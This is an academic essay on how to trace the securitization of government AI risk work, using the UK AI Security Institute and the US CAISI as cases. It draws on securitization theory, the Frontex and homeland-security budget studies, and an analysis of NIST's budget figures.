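# Tracing the securitization of AI through budgets, staffing, contracts and organizational records

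## Securitization, and why researchers look beyond official speech

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the late 1980s and have since applied it to issues such as migration, drug trafficking and environmental change. Early studies concentrated on speech, examining how leaders present something as a threat and whether others accept the claim. Later studies examine what governments do, such as the databases they build and the people they put in charge of a problem.

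Both kinds of evidence are relevant to AI risk work, meaning government work to assess or reduce harms from AI systems, whatever its official label. In 2025 the British government renamed its public body for testing advanced AI models the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American government renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ministers explained what the new names meant, but their explanations are not enough to establish whether the work changed.

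### Securitization through speech and through practice

The speech-act approach took its standard form in 1998, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the old link between security and survival but shifted attention from security issues to the way people construct them. In the philosophy of language, a speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as a promise, a bet or the naming of a ship. On this view, the word "security" works the same way. An actor with enough standing declares that something threatens the existence of a state, a people or some other valued thing, and asks for measures outside normal politics. But Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

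*‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, opens with a plain example of securitization, George W. Bush's case against Iraq. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Bush was the speaker, the American public was the audience, and war was the exceptional measure.

The role of the audience also creates problems for the approach. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that the claim of threat gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and the review points out that nobody has a clear way to detect this. There may be several audiences, and they may disagree. Before the invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but won Parliament's formal agreement. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign that an audience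 has accepted the claim. But policies change by degrees, and a researcher who uses that sign has already moved from speeches to the record of what governments did. Another difficulty, raised by Balzacq (2005), is that many people who invoke security do not mean what they say.

The practice approach starts from the record of what governments did. Its best-known proponents are Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and Balzacq. *Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) summarizes Bigo's argument that security need not involve survival or urgency and consists largely of mundane bureaucratic decisions. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drugs as one continuous field, and the habits and tools of that field shape how everyone else sees those subjects. In *What's in an act?*, Huysmans calls the banal devices involved "little security nothings".

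For example, Tugba Basaran, whose work the review describes, found that states often use ordinary laws to create airport waiting zones, where officials hold travellers they have not admitted to the country. Holding people this way looks like an exceptional power, but no leader has to announce a threat to the nation's existence to create the zones. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) treat speech as one kind of practice among several, alongside know-how, routine and technology, and argue that words alone cannot explain how security operates.

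In *The Policy Tools of Securitization*, Balzacq (2008) made the argument that matters most for researchers who work with records. Balzacq argued that an issue can become a security matter, or become more of one, without the assent of any identifiable audience. The speech-act test requires that assent, so if Balzacq is right, researchers who wait for a declaration and a show of acceptance will miss cases. Balzacq proposed studying policy instruments instead, asking what a tool does and what follows from its use.

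Balzacq's test case was information exchange, the European Union's main tool against terrorism. He found that counter-terrorism had taken its subject out of ordinary political debate and made police work rely more on intelligence. It had also crossed the EU's "pillars", the legal compartments that then kept foreign policy apart from police cooperation. According to the review, Balzacq also observed that as databases became able to work together, some of the people who ran them became security professionals. None of these changes depended on a speech, though one could have accompanied any of them. Later studies of Frontex, the EU's border agency, applied the same reasoning to the daily work of a single organization.

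The practice approach has critics too. Bourbeau complains that it gives little guidance on how to tell a security practice from any other political practice, so researchers must justify which ones they select. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, reports a stronger objection from Wæver, that a pure practice view would end in a one-to-one map of every interaction between people. Such a view would also replace responsibility with causes, because it would attribute outcomes to routine rather than to anyone's decision.

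These objections are serious for records research. A researcher may use a recruit from an intelligence agency, or a joint project with a defence laboratory, as an indicator, which is an observable feature of a record taken as evidence for or against securitization. But the recruit may have been the best engineer who applied. The researcher therefore needs to say beforehand why a feature should count as evidence, and what would support the opposite conclusion.

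Researchers still need to study speeches. Vuori, who defends the speech-act approach, argues that a declaration can itself alter rights and duties, regardless of how listeners feel about it. A minister who announces a new team and instructs it to start work is acting as well as speaking. It therefore seems best to accept that securitization can happen through speech, practice or both, and to look for each separately. Bourbeau similarly argues that the two approaches describe different parts of one process. Speech-act scholars are good at explaining turning points, while practice scholars are good at explaining how an arrangement persists.

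### What "AI security" can mean

Before anyone can measure the securitization of AI, they have to deal with an ambiguity in the phrase "AI security". Officials and researchers use it for at least three different things:

- AI as a threat to national security. The danger comes from an AI system, or from a person who uses one, and it falls on the public. A model might help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyber-attack.
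- The protection of AI systems from attack. Here the system is the thing at risk, for instance from someone who corrupts its training data or gets round its access controls.
- AI as a tool of defence. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI in their own work.

Engineers generally use "security" to mean the protection of systems. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), defines AI security mainly as the capacity of models, data and systems to withstand threats, misuse and hostile attack. Zhao also borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security is about the harm the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao first illustrates the difference with the renaming of AISI, but the example fits the rule awkwardly. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon harms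 its surroundings, which the rule treats as a safety problem, yet this is exactly what the British government means by "security".

AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, saw AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. The government described the partnership more narrowly, saying that the two bodies would assess the risks that advanced AI poses.

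A study that does not say which meaning of "AI security" it measures can reach badly wrong conclusions. If a government's spending on "AI security" doubles, the extra money might pay for testing whether models can assist with weapons, protecting model files better against theft, or new surveillance software for an army. Only the tests bear directly on whether the government has come to treat AI risk as a security matter, so a rise in total spending cannot show this until the spending is broken down by purpose.

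The subject here is AI as a threat to national security, but the protection of AI systems is included where official records mix the two, as American records do. The task list for CAISI in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) begins with guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", followed by evaluations of AI capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". A later item, on hidden backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, fits both categories, so anyone counting CAISI's "security" work has to decide how to classify it.

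### Two institutes and their new names

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a temporary taskforce, which the government launched in April 2023. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee, dates the announcement of a permanent successor to 26 October. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched AISI on 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". A launch text quoted by Infosecurity Magazine described a wide remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI.

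The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, advises policymakers and funds outside research. The subjects listed on its website include cyber misuse, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how they influence people's views, and how society can adapt to them. Some of these are security subjects only if security is defined broadly.

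The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) described its main job as leading the government's safety evaluations of advanced AI. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds several tasks with little connection to national security, including authenticating AI-generated content and reducing algorithmic discrimination.

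Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor from a different party, renamed the British institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". It also announces a new criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias.

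"Always" is hard to reconcile with a launch text that named bias among the risks to explore. But that text is also only official speech. Perhaps the institute's staff never did much on bias, in which case Kyle described existing practice accurately and the 2023 remit was misleading. Or perhaps they did, and the work stopped or moved elsewhere, which would also be compatible with Kyle's statements.

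The American institute's new task list focuses on security, but its new name does not reflect this. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still contained "safety". The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contained neither "safety" nor "security", and Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under the task list in the same statement, however, CAISI is to concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess adversaries' AI systems, and coordinate with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The list omits the 2023 tasks on discrimination and content authentication. A researcher who went by names alone would record securitization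 in London and its reverse in Washington, and would miss the shift toward security in the American tasks.

(The centre's name has changed once more, to the one that heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, following the order in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI serves as its name here for every period.)

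Observers immediately disagreed about what the American change meant. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* contained the opposite judgement, that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Both pieces appeared within about a month of the announcement, too soon for there to be much evidence of whether the institute's work had changed. Axios had already suggested that the resources the administration put into NIST would be a better guide to its priorities than the name.

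Both renamings therefore raise the question of whether the work changed or only the name, and, if both changed, which changed first. Bourbeau sets out two possible sequences. Speech may come first, with practice following and entrenching the new understanding, or practice may come first, with speech later legitimizing an existing arrangement. If speech came first in Britain, most of the new security staff, money and partners would have arrived after February 2025. If practice came first, many of them would have arrived before then, while the institute still had "safety" in its name. A third possibility is relabelling, in which existing work gets a new name but does not change. The answer may differ between Britain and the United States.

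Researchers have to find dates of that kind outside the announcements. They can use six kinds of source: budget documents, job postings and other staff records, contract and grant databases, organization charts and mandates, documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and interviews with officials.

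## How earlier studies turned routine work into evidence

Scholars have applied securitization theory to migration in Europe more often than to any other issue, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, and some of them have drawn opposite conclusions from the same material. For anyone who wants to study AI risk work in a similar way, these disagreements show which findings rest on the records and which rest on how the researcher defined security.

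### Two tests for a securitizing practice

In 2010 Sarah Léonard published a study of Frontex, the agency that has coordinated EU countries' border guards since 2005. *FRONTEX and the Securitization of Migrants through Practices* (Léonard, 2011), a seminar version of the study, explains why speeches were a poor source in this case. EU institutions mostly spoke of asylum and migration as humanitarian issues, and the EU has no government or president to make the dramatic declarations national leaders make.

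Bigo had never given a precise definition of a securitizing practice, so Léonard built one from Balzacq's work on policy tools. On her definition, it is an activity that in itself gives observers the idea that the issue is a security threat. Sending tanks to deal with a problem is the obvious example. An activity qualifies if it meets at least one of two tests:

- Governments have traditionally used it against things that most people regard as security threats, such as terrorism, drug trafficking or invasion.
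- It is "out of the ordinary", meaning that governments have rarely or never applied it to this issue in this political setting. It need not be illegal or an emergency measure.

Léonard then went through the six tasks in the agency's founding regulation. The largest, coordinating joint border operations, cost about €40 million in 2009. Léonard argued that operations at sea met both tests. States had traditionally mounted them against military attack, piracy and drug trafficking, and Frontex's were unusually sophisticated and legally doubtful, since they might send people back to persecution. In its risk analysis, Frontex called its information "intelligence", a word absent from its founding regulation. In 2009 it opened a situation centre like those NATO and others had used to monitor traditional threats. Its research unit held a workshop on drones and built ties with surveillance companies.

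The other three tasks were training, emergency assistance and the return of migrants. Courses for border guards covered detecting false documents and aerial surveillance. In emergencies, Frontex could call on rapid intervention teams, to which member states had to contribute guards. It had deployed these teams only once, but it held four training exercises for them in 2009 alone. It also helped countries share deportation flights, such as a 2009 flight that Austria organized with eight other countries to return 50 people to Nigeria.

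Léonard concluded that all six tasks involved securitizing practices, but not that Frontex was driving the process. Member states controlled most of what the agency did, and she called it a "rather weak actor". The same caution applies to a small government institute whose ministers choose its priorities.

The evidence for the six findings is uneven. The sea operations are a strong case, because Léonard could point to the ships, the semi-military forces that took part and the legal disputes. The argument about "intelligence" concerns a choice of word, which is closer to speech than to practice. Léonard's conclusion counts the deportation flights as passing both tests, although her discussion argues only that they were out of the ordinary. An activity has to pass only one of the two tests, and they are so broad that it is hard to think of a border agency's task that would fail both. Léonard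 also assumed that migration in the EU was already securitized, and asked only how Frontex helped to keep it so. Researchers who study AI cannot make the same assumption, because they are trying to find out whether AI has been securitized.

### From a yes-or-no test to a continuum

A decade later, Léonard and Kaunert, in *The Securitization of Migration in the European Union*, compared Frontex's work during the migration crises of 2005–2006 and 2015–2016. They treated security as a matter of degree, using political scientist Rita Abrahamsen's continuum from normality through worry and risk to existential threat. Léonard had cited the continuum in the earlier study but still classified each activity as either securitizing or not.

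The main reason for using a continuum was that the speech-act approach equates security with survival, so it cannot capture an issue that is becoming more of a security matter but is not yet treated as a threat to existence. A continuum can capture this, as well as movement back towards normality. It was also better suited to a comparison over time, because all of Frontex's tasks had already passed the earlier yes-or-no test and repeating it could hardly have shown an increase.

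Léonard and Kaunert also changed the tests. They kept the test for practices normally used against security threats, but replaced the "out of the ordinary" test with one for cooperation with military, police and other traditional security bodies. Cooperation is easier to check because joint operations, liaison posts and data transfers produce documents.

Frontex's response was much larger in the second crisis than in the first. In 2006 it coordinated Operation Hera to stop boats from West Africa reaching the Canary Islands. Hera's first two phases had a budget of €3.5 million. Only three countries other than Spain confirmed ships or aircraft for the sea patrols, and two weeks after the official start just one Portuguese corvette was on patrol. Between January and August 2016, Frontex had 667 officers and 19 vessels in its operation off Greece, and 523 officers and nine vessels in its operation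 off Italy. It also posted liaison officers to a NATO naval mission in the Aegean Sea and passed intelligence from interviews with migrants to Europol, the EU's police agency. Léonard and Kaunert concluded that Frontex had moved towards the "existential threat" end of the continuum.

The figures for ships and staff are weak evidence for that conclusion. More than a million people arrived in 2015, so a border agency with no change of outlook would also have needed more boats. The links with NATO and Europol are better evidence, since a heavier workload does not by itself explain why a border agency would work with a military alliance. But the continuum has no units, so Léonard and Kaunert placed Frontex on it by judgement, and another researcher could accept all their facts and place the agency elsewhere.

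### Records that count against securitization

By contrast, Christina Boswell's *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11* (2007) found little sign, in either speech or practice, that European governments had come to treat migration control as a matter of security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many scholars believed the attacks had led them to do so.

At first, politicians connected terrorism with migration. In Britain, Home Secretary David Blunkett said the country would not offer hospitality to terrorists, and Germany's interior minister made similar statements. But by the end of 2001 the link had almost disappeared from debates on irregular migration. Spain is Boswell's most striking case. Most of the suspects held after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 were Moroccan, and Morocco was the main source of Spain's irregular migrants. Yet within days the new prime minister announced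 a move away from security in migration policy. In 2005 his government legalized more than 700,000 migrants, of whom Moroccans were the largest group.

As evidence of practice, Boswell used the minutes of the roughly monthly meetings of EU justice and home affairs ministers. She considered them a better guide to officials' priorities than the more prominent conclusions of EU summits. The minutes showed counter-terrorism officials seeking access to databases designed wholly or partly for migration control. These included Eurodac, which held asylum seekers' fingerprints so that governments could work out which country should handle a claim, and a planned visa database. A draft law of January 2005 restricted the visa data to asylum, immigration and visa authorities, but in March ministers decided that counter-terrorism officials should have access too.

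Balzacq saw the linking of such databases as a sign of securitization. Boswell objected that if migration control had become securitized, immigration agencies would have adopted the aims and methods of counter-terrorism. Instead, counter-terrorism agencies were using the tools of migration control, and EU migration policy still followed goals and timetables that governments had set before the attacks.

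In Boswell's explanation, organizations want to reduce uncertainty and protect their established routines, as well as to gain power. She argued that much of the securitization literature assumes they want power, with security agencies either pushing into new policy areas or moving decisions to the EU level to escape scrutiny at home. Immigration agencies, she added, have particular reasons to resist a security agenda. They have to keep out unwanted migrants while admitting workers, students and tourists, and they can never exclude as many people as politicians promise. They may therefore prefer to leave their goals vague, a habit for which Boswell borrowed the term "deliberate malintegration". A security agenda would raise the public's expectations, and better data would expose the agencies' failures.

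Boswell's evidence about motives is weaker than her evidence about databases. She wrote mostly about what agencies "may" prefer, and supported the point with descriptions of the British Home Office, including Blunkett's recollection that it was "reactive, an absorber of punishments". She also qualified her finding, accepting that rhetoric about sea crossings and people-smuggling had a security flavour before 2001, and that the needs of security agencies would probably change the technology of migration control. But she showed that records can count against a claim of securitization, provided the researcher knows what the agency was doing before and checks who adopted whose methods.

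An intelligence agency's use of an AI institute's test results is therefore weak evidence that the institute has changed. It would be stronger evidence if the agency had begun to decide what the institute tests. Boswell's reasoning also suggests that technical staff may resist a security agenda that their minister has announced, for example because secrecy would stop them publishing their research.

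### The homeland security budget and relabelling

Budget totals can be badly misleading evidence of change, as US spending on "homeland security" after 2001 shows. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Proposed Homeland Security Budget for 2013* (2012) reports a total of $12.7 billion for 2002 and $51.1 billion for 2003, both in 2012 dollars, which makes security spending appear to have quadrupled in a year.

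Much of the jump came from a change in what officials counted. From 2003 they included all border and aviation security, which earlier totals had left out, although the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard had been doing much of this work for decades. The 2003 figure also includes emergency money, while the 2002 figure omits $15.1 billion that Congress added after the attacks. Including that money raises the 2002 total to $27.8 billion, which means that spending less than doubled. *Federal Funding for Homeland Security*, an April 2004 brief from the Congressional Budget Office, gives totals that include emergency money and border enforcement in both years. On that basis, spending rose by 29 per cent, from $33.0 billion to $42.5 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

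The problem recurred in 2007, when the Department of Defense changed how it calculated its homeland security spending. It applied the new method only to 2005 and later years, so its reported spending doubled between 2004 and 2005.

A department's name was no better a guide. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security had about $37 billion, but only $24 billion went to work that met the government's own definition of homeland security. The rest paid for things like disaster relief and marine safety. Other departments spent another $17 billion on homeland security. The government's homeland security money came from some 200 budget accounts, most of which mainly funded something else. The mismatch has lasted. In the Lewistown Sentinel (2026), Amy Pate, who directs a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, described the department as largely not a terrorism-prevention agency.

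Agencies also have a motive to relabel their work. In *Federal Budgeting After September 11th*, Joyce (2005) argued that federal agencies had "almost certainly" begun to justify their requests on security grounds, because that was where the money was. He did not count such requests, but he showed that the tactic was old. In 1952 an official of the National Labor Relations Board, which deals with disputes between employers and unions, told Congress that every agency would claim to be essential to the war effort, and then made the same claim for the Board.

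Some of the growth came from new work rather than relabelling. The government created an agency to take over airport security. The health department's homeland security funding rose from about $300 million in 2001 to more than $4 billion in 2004, and about half of the increase paid for research on detecting and combating biological agents. To separate new work from relabelled work, a researcher has to trace each activity back to before the label existed. Likewise, if a government moves an existing model-testing programme into a budget line called "AI security", the line will grow without any new work.

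### Baselines, comparisons and indicators

These studies suggest that any indicator of securitization in AI risk work needs both a baseline measured before the supposed shift and a comparison unit, meaning a similar body that did not go through it.

Without a baseline, a researcher can show that an institute's work resembles security work, but not that the resemblance has grown. The baseline also has to be close enough in time to limit other explanations for a change. To test whether the 2001 attacks had securitized immigration policy, Lahav and colleagues (2014) compared surveys of Members of the European Parliament from 1993 and 2004, but many other events in those eleven years could have changed politicians' minds.

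Announcements can also mislead about when a change began. In May 2015, weeks after hundreds of migrants drowned off Lampedusa, the European Commission proposed "hotspots" where EU agencies would register new arrivals. Léonard and Kaunert point out that officials had been preparing the proposal for months, though many people took it as a response to the crisis. Likewise, when a minister announces a new team along with an institute's new name, the team may be much older than the name. It therefore makes sense to start AISI's baseline with the taskforce that preceded it, which gives 22 months of records before the renaming. CAISI existed for only 19 months before it was renamed.

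One of Léonard's original tests, whether an activity is out of the ordinary, doesn't work for institutes this young. Almost everything they do is out of the ordinary, so nearly all AI testing would look like securitization. The revised test, cooperation with security bodies, is more useful here.

The comparison unit controls for changes that affect the whole government. Suppose the share of an institute's job advertisements requiring a security clearance rises from 10 to 30 per cent, while the share in the rest of its department rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Then 15 of the 20 points probably reflect a general tightening of the rules, and the institute's own shift can explain only the other 5. For AISI, a suitable comparison might be another technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and for CAISI another NIST programme. Neither would be perfect, because few teams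 do similar work.

The table below applies these lessons to the six kinds of source. Each entry refers to a change from the baseline that is larger than any change in the comparison unit.

| Source | Evidence for securitization | Evidence against | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | Money moves from other harms, such as bias, to weapons and cyber misuse; a defence or interior ministry starts paying for the work | The division of money between purposes stays the same | The total grows; an old programme appears under a security heading |
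| Job postings and staff records | More posts involve work on hostile actors; more staff arrive on loan from security agencies | The mix of duties stays the same under new job titles | One recruit comes from an intelligence agency; more posts require a clearance |
| Contract and grant databases | New contracts ask for work on national security threats, and grants for other subjects end | The same suppliers carry on with the same tasks | A defence company supplies ordinary computing or office services |
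| Organization charts and mandates | A security body gains a say in what the institute tests or publishes | The institute still sets its own programme and reports to the same officials | The institute gets a new name; a joint team exists on paper |
| Documents released under FOI | Internal papers show officials dropping or restricting work for security reasons | Internal papers show the same priorities before and after the announcement | The government refuses a request on national security grounds |
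| Interviews with officials | Staff who were there before and after describe specific changes in their tasks | The same staff describe a new name and little else | Officials speak in general terms about a new focus on security |

The ambiguous entries are often the easiest to find, so researchers may be tempted to rely on them. A refused FOI request, for instance, may show only that one document mentioned an intelligence agency. Before collecting the data, the researcher should also decide how large a change would count as evidence.

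### Can practice alone securitize an issue?

Even a complete set of indicators would not satisfy every securitization scholar. Speech-act theorists object that if every routine that resembles security work counts as securitization, the concept no longer distinguishes it from ordinary government.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde applied a strict standard, and thought that attempts to securitize the environment had mostly led to "politicization only", in which an issue receives more public attention and government action but no exceptional treatment. The political scientist Olaf Corry made a related distinction between security policy, which tries to block a direct threat to existence by exceptional means, and risk policy, which manages the conditions that might one day lead to harm. Testing an AI model before its release looks much more like risk policy. Neal similarly argued that Frontex had grown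 out of a "risk approach" and not out of successful claims about a threat.

Practice scholars have several replies. Léonard and Kaunert note that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde accepted that a lasting threat can become part of an institution's routine, after which nobody needs to declare it again, and that security services may act without any public justification. The airport waiting zones Basaran studied rest on ordinary law, which suggests that whether a measure is exceptional is a poor test of whether it is a security measure. Léonard acknowledged that scholars with a narrower concept of security might see some of Frontex's practices as mere risk management, but she chose a broader concept that includes risk. The continuum keeps existential threat as its end point, so not every routine counts as equally serious.

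The last reply is the most convincing, but a problem remains with Léonard's method, which often infers what a practice means from its resemblance to other practices. The American budget analysts found that governments respond to terrorist attacks and natural disasters in similar ways and with many of the same assets. A rapid-response team or a situation centre may therefore show only that officials expect an emergency. To show that they expect an enemy, a researcher would need to know what the team or centre prepares for and who directs it.

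A speech-act scholar reading an AI institute's records would look for a claim of existential threat, a sign that others accepted it, such as a vote in parliament, and a measure that breaks the normal rules. Emergency funding or a suspension of normal hiring procedures might count as such a measure if officials justified it by the threat. A practice scholar would accept a sustained move towards the tools, staff and partners of security agencies as evidence of securitization, whether or not anyone had announced it.

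Suppose an institute doubles its joint projects with a defence laboratory, but no minister calls AI an existential threat and no rule is suspended. A practice scholar could reasonably say that AI had moved along the continuum, while a speech-act scholar would see ordinary administration. More records would not settle the matter, because the two scholars disagree only about what to call these events. Balzacq (2018), in *Théories de la sécuritisation, 1989-2018*, argues that the two camps exaggerate their differences and recommends judging each approach by what it contributes to empirical research. For AI risk work, it is practical to report changes in routine work separately from exceptional measures, so that readers who hold either definition can use the findings.

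## Budget documents

Governments publish budgets every year in much the same form, which makes them the easiest records to compare over time. But a small programme can have several budget figures at once, because each is published at a particular stage of the budget process. In 2026, well-informed people put CAISI's annual funding at $10 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each figure was defensible.

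### The stages of a budget line

In the United States, an agency drafts a budget request, its department and the White House budget office revise it, and the president sends it to Congress. The request shows what an administration was willing to defend in public, but not that anyone spent the money. It also reflects older thinking than its date suggests. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, lists the Department of Commerce's review of the fiscal 2028 request as a next step, although fiscal 2028 does not begin until October 2027.

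Congress authorizes a programme by passing a law that establishes it and may name a sum for later years. This law supplies no money, and Congress can fund a programme without authorizing it, as it has done with CAISI. Congress grants the money through an appropriation. For a small programme, the figure often appears only in an explanatory statement published with the appropriations act. Agencies normally follow this statement even though it usually lacks the force of law. Finally, the agency obligates the money, legally committing itself by hiring people, signing contracts or awarding grants.

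The British process has fewer steps. In a spending review, the Treasury sets limits for each department, usually for several years. Each year the department then asks Parliament for money in documents called Estimates, and after the year ends it reports what it spent, known as the outturn, in audited accounts. Parliament almost never changes an Estimate, whereas the US Congress often grants a different sum from the one requested, and the difference is evidence of what legislators think.

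| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | President's request | Spending review settlement | What the government says it wants to fund | That the money will arrive |
| Permission | Authorization | No regular equivalent | That legislators want the programme to exist | That it has any money |
| Grant | Appropriation | Estimates | How much the agency may commit, and for what broad purpose | That the agency uses it |
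| Use | Obligations | Outturn in the annual accounts | How much the agency committed or used | What its staff did with it |

In the speech-act approach to securitization, a budget request that cites a threat to justify new money resembles the speaker's claim, and an appropriation that grants the money for that reason is a fairly good sign that one audience, the legislature, has accepted the claim. Scholars who study securitization as practice would care more about obligations, because an agency can change what it buys without any argument in Congress.

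American and British budget figures need careful comparison because the two governments record spending differently. An American agency generally records the full value of a commitment when it makes it, while a British department records a cost as it uses the goods or services. A two-year testing contract could therefore appear all at once in American records and in instalments in British ones. The financial years also differ. Britain's runs from April to March, so AISI's first full year under its new name was 2025–26. The American year runs from October to September. Fiscal 2025 is a poor baseline for the US institute because it covers eight months under the old name and four under the new one. Fiscal 2024 is a better baseline, although the institute was only just starting up then.

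### What NIST requested for CAISI

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $853.9 million, less than half of the $1.847 billion the agency received for 2026. About two-thirds of the drop comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress had added for 2026. Artificial intelligence is the only programme that would grow. Its funding would rise by $16.053 million to $73 million, and the entire increase would go to CAISI, on top of its $11 million base.

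NIST divides the increase into two parts, rounded to the nearest million:

- $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to identify their "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats".
- $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

NIST puts three purposes into the $11 million item without dividing the money between them, so a researcher can't tell how much is for work on threats to national security. The first purpose is measuring performance, for example by testing how well a model writes software. The second is protecting AI systems, which includes looking for vulnerabilities by testing whether an outsider can make a model ignore its instructions. The third is national security, which includes testing whether a model helps someone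 make a chemical weapon. CAISI's staff might run all three tests on the same model in the same week.

If none of the $5 million for published evaluations is for security work, then security accounts for at most $11 million, or 69 per cent of the increase. The amount must be above zero, since NIST names national security threats as one purpose of the testing, but NIST does not specify a minimum. Some of the $5 million may also be for security work, because an evaluation of a Chinese model could deal largely with its usefulness for cyber-attacks. If all of the evaluations could count, the upper bound rises to 100 per cent.

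A figure in the middle is useful only as an illustration, because nothing in the request supports dividing the testing money equally between its three purposes. An equal division would give national security $3.7 million, or 23 per cent of the increase. Counting vulnerabilities as security too would raise this to $7.3 million, or 46 per cent. The choice between the two percentages depends entirely on what the researcher means by "AI security".

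NIST does not say how CAISI's existing $11 million is divided, so even an exact figure would not show that its work had shifted toward national security. Half of the base, $5.5 million, might already go to security work. In that case, the security share of CAISI's $27 million would fall from 50 per cent to 20 per cent if none of the new money went to such work, and rise to 61 per cent if all of the new testing money did.

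Another table in the request breaks down the $16.053 million increase by type of spending. Pay and benefits account for $5.1 million, contracts for research and for services from outside government account for another $5.1 million, and the rest covers items such as equipment, utilities and grants. Payments to other federal bodies come to $579,000, less than 4 per cent of the increase, so CAISI plans to pass little of the new money to the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. The request also lists the 34 posts the money would create, and these are better evidence of its purpose than the spending totals.

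### The target for reports and the cut to cybersecurity

NIST attaches a target to the increase. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight testing and evaluation reports in 2027, compared with four without it. By 2029 the numbers would be 12 and five. Budget documents rarely include targets that outsiders can check. But this one counts reports regardless of subject, which limits its use for tracing securitization. CAISI could meet the 2027 target with eight reports on bioweapons or eight on how accurately models answer medical questions.

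The target also counts only published reports. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking why in August. The published count would fall to zero if officials stopped to keep the work secret as it became more of a security matter, but also if they stopped because staff had left or companies had objected. The target therefore needs a second source before it can indicate either more or less securitization.

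The same request would cut NIST's cybersecurity and privacy line by $4.522 million, or 5 per cent. A search for the word "security" would find this cut, but it is weak evidence against securitization because the line pays mostly for a different kind of security, the protection of computer systems and personal data. The administration also seems to have protected the line relative to the other laboratory programmes it wanted to shrink, all of which would lose a larger share. NIST would lose 35 per cent of its biotechnology money, 32 per cent of its quantum money and about a fifth of its money for basic measurement science.

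The size of the cut also depends on the starting point. NIST measures it from a 2027 "base", which is the 2026 appropriation plus an allowance for inflation. The line received $88.0 million for 2026 and would receive $85.0 million for 2027, a cut of $3.0 million in actual dollars.

### Why CAISI seems to have three budgets

The difference between the enacted sum and the inflation-adjusted base also explains why two official sources give different totals for the CAISI request. Both start CAISI at $11 million, but NIST's submission lists an increase of $16 million, to $27 million, while Gates and Szakal's slides list one of $17 million, to $28 million. The submission measures the AI line's rise to $73 million from the adjusted base of $56.947 million. Measured from the $56.0 million that NIST received for 2026, the rise is $17.0 million, the increase the slides give for AI. The slides appear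 to attribute all of it to CAISI, including $947,000 that only keeps the AI line level with inflation. The administration did not raise its request between spring and June, though a researcher comparing the documents might think it had.

CAISI's current funding is harder to determine. The $10 million figure comes from the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations, which, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), President Trump signed into law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. Under the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million is to expand that work through CAISI, so CAISI could receive less than $10 million.

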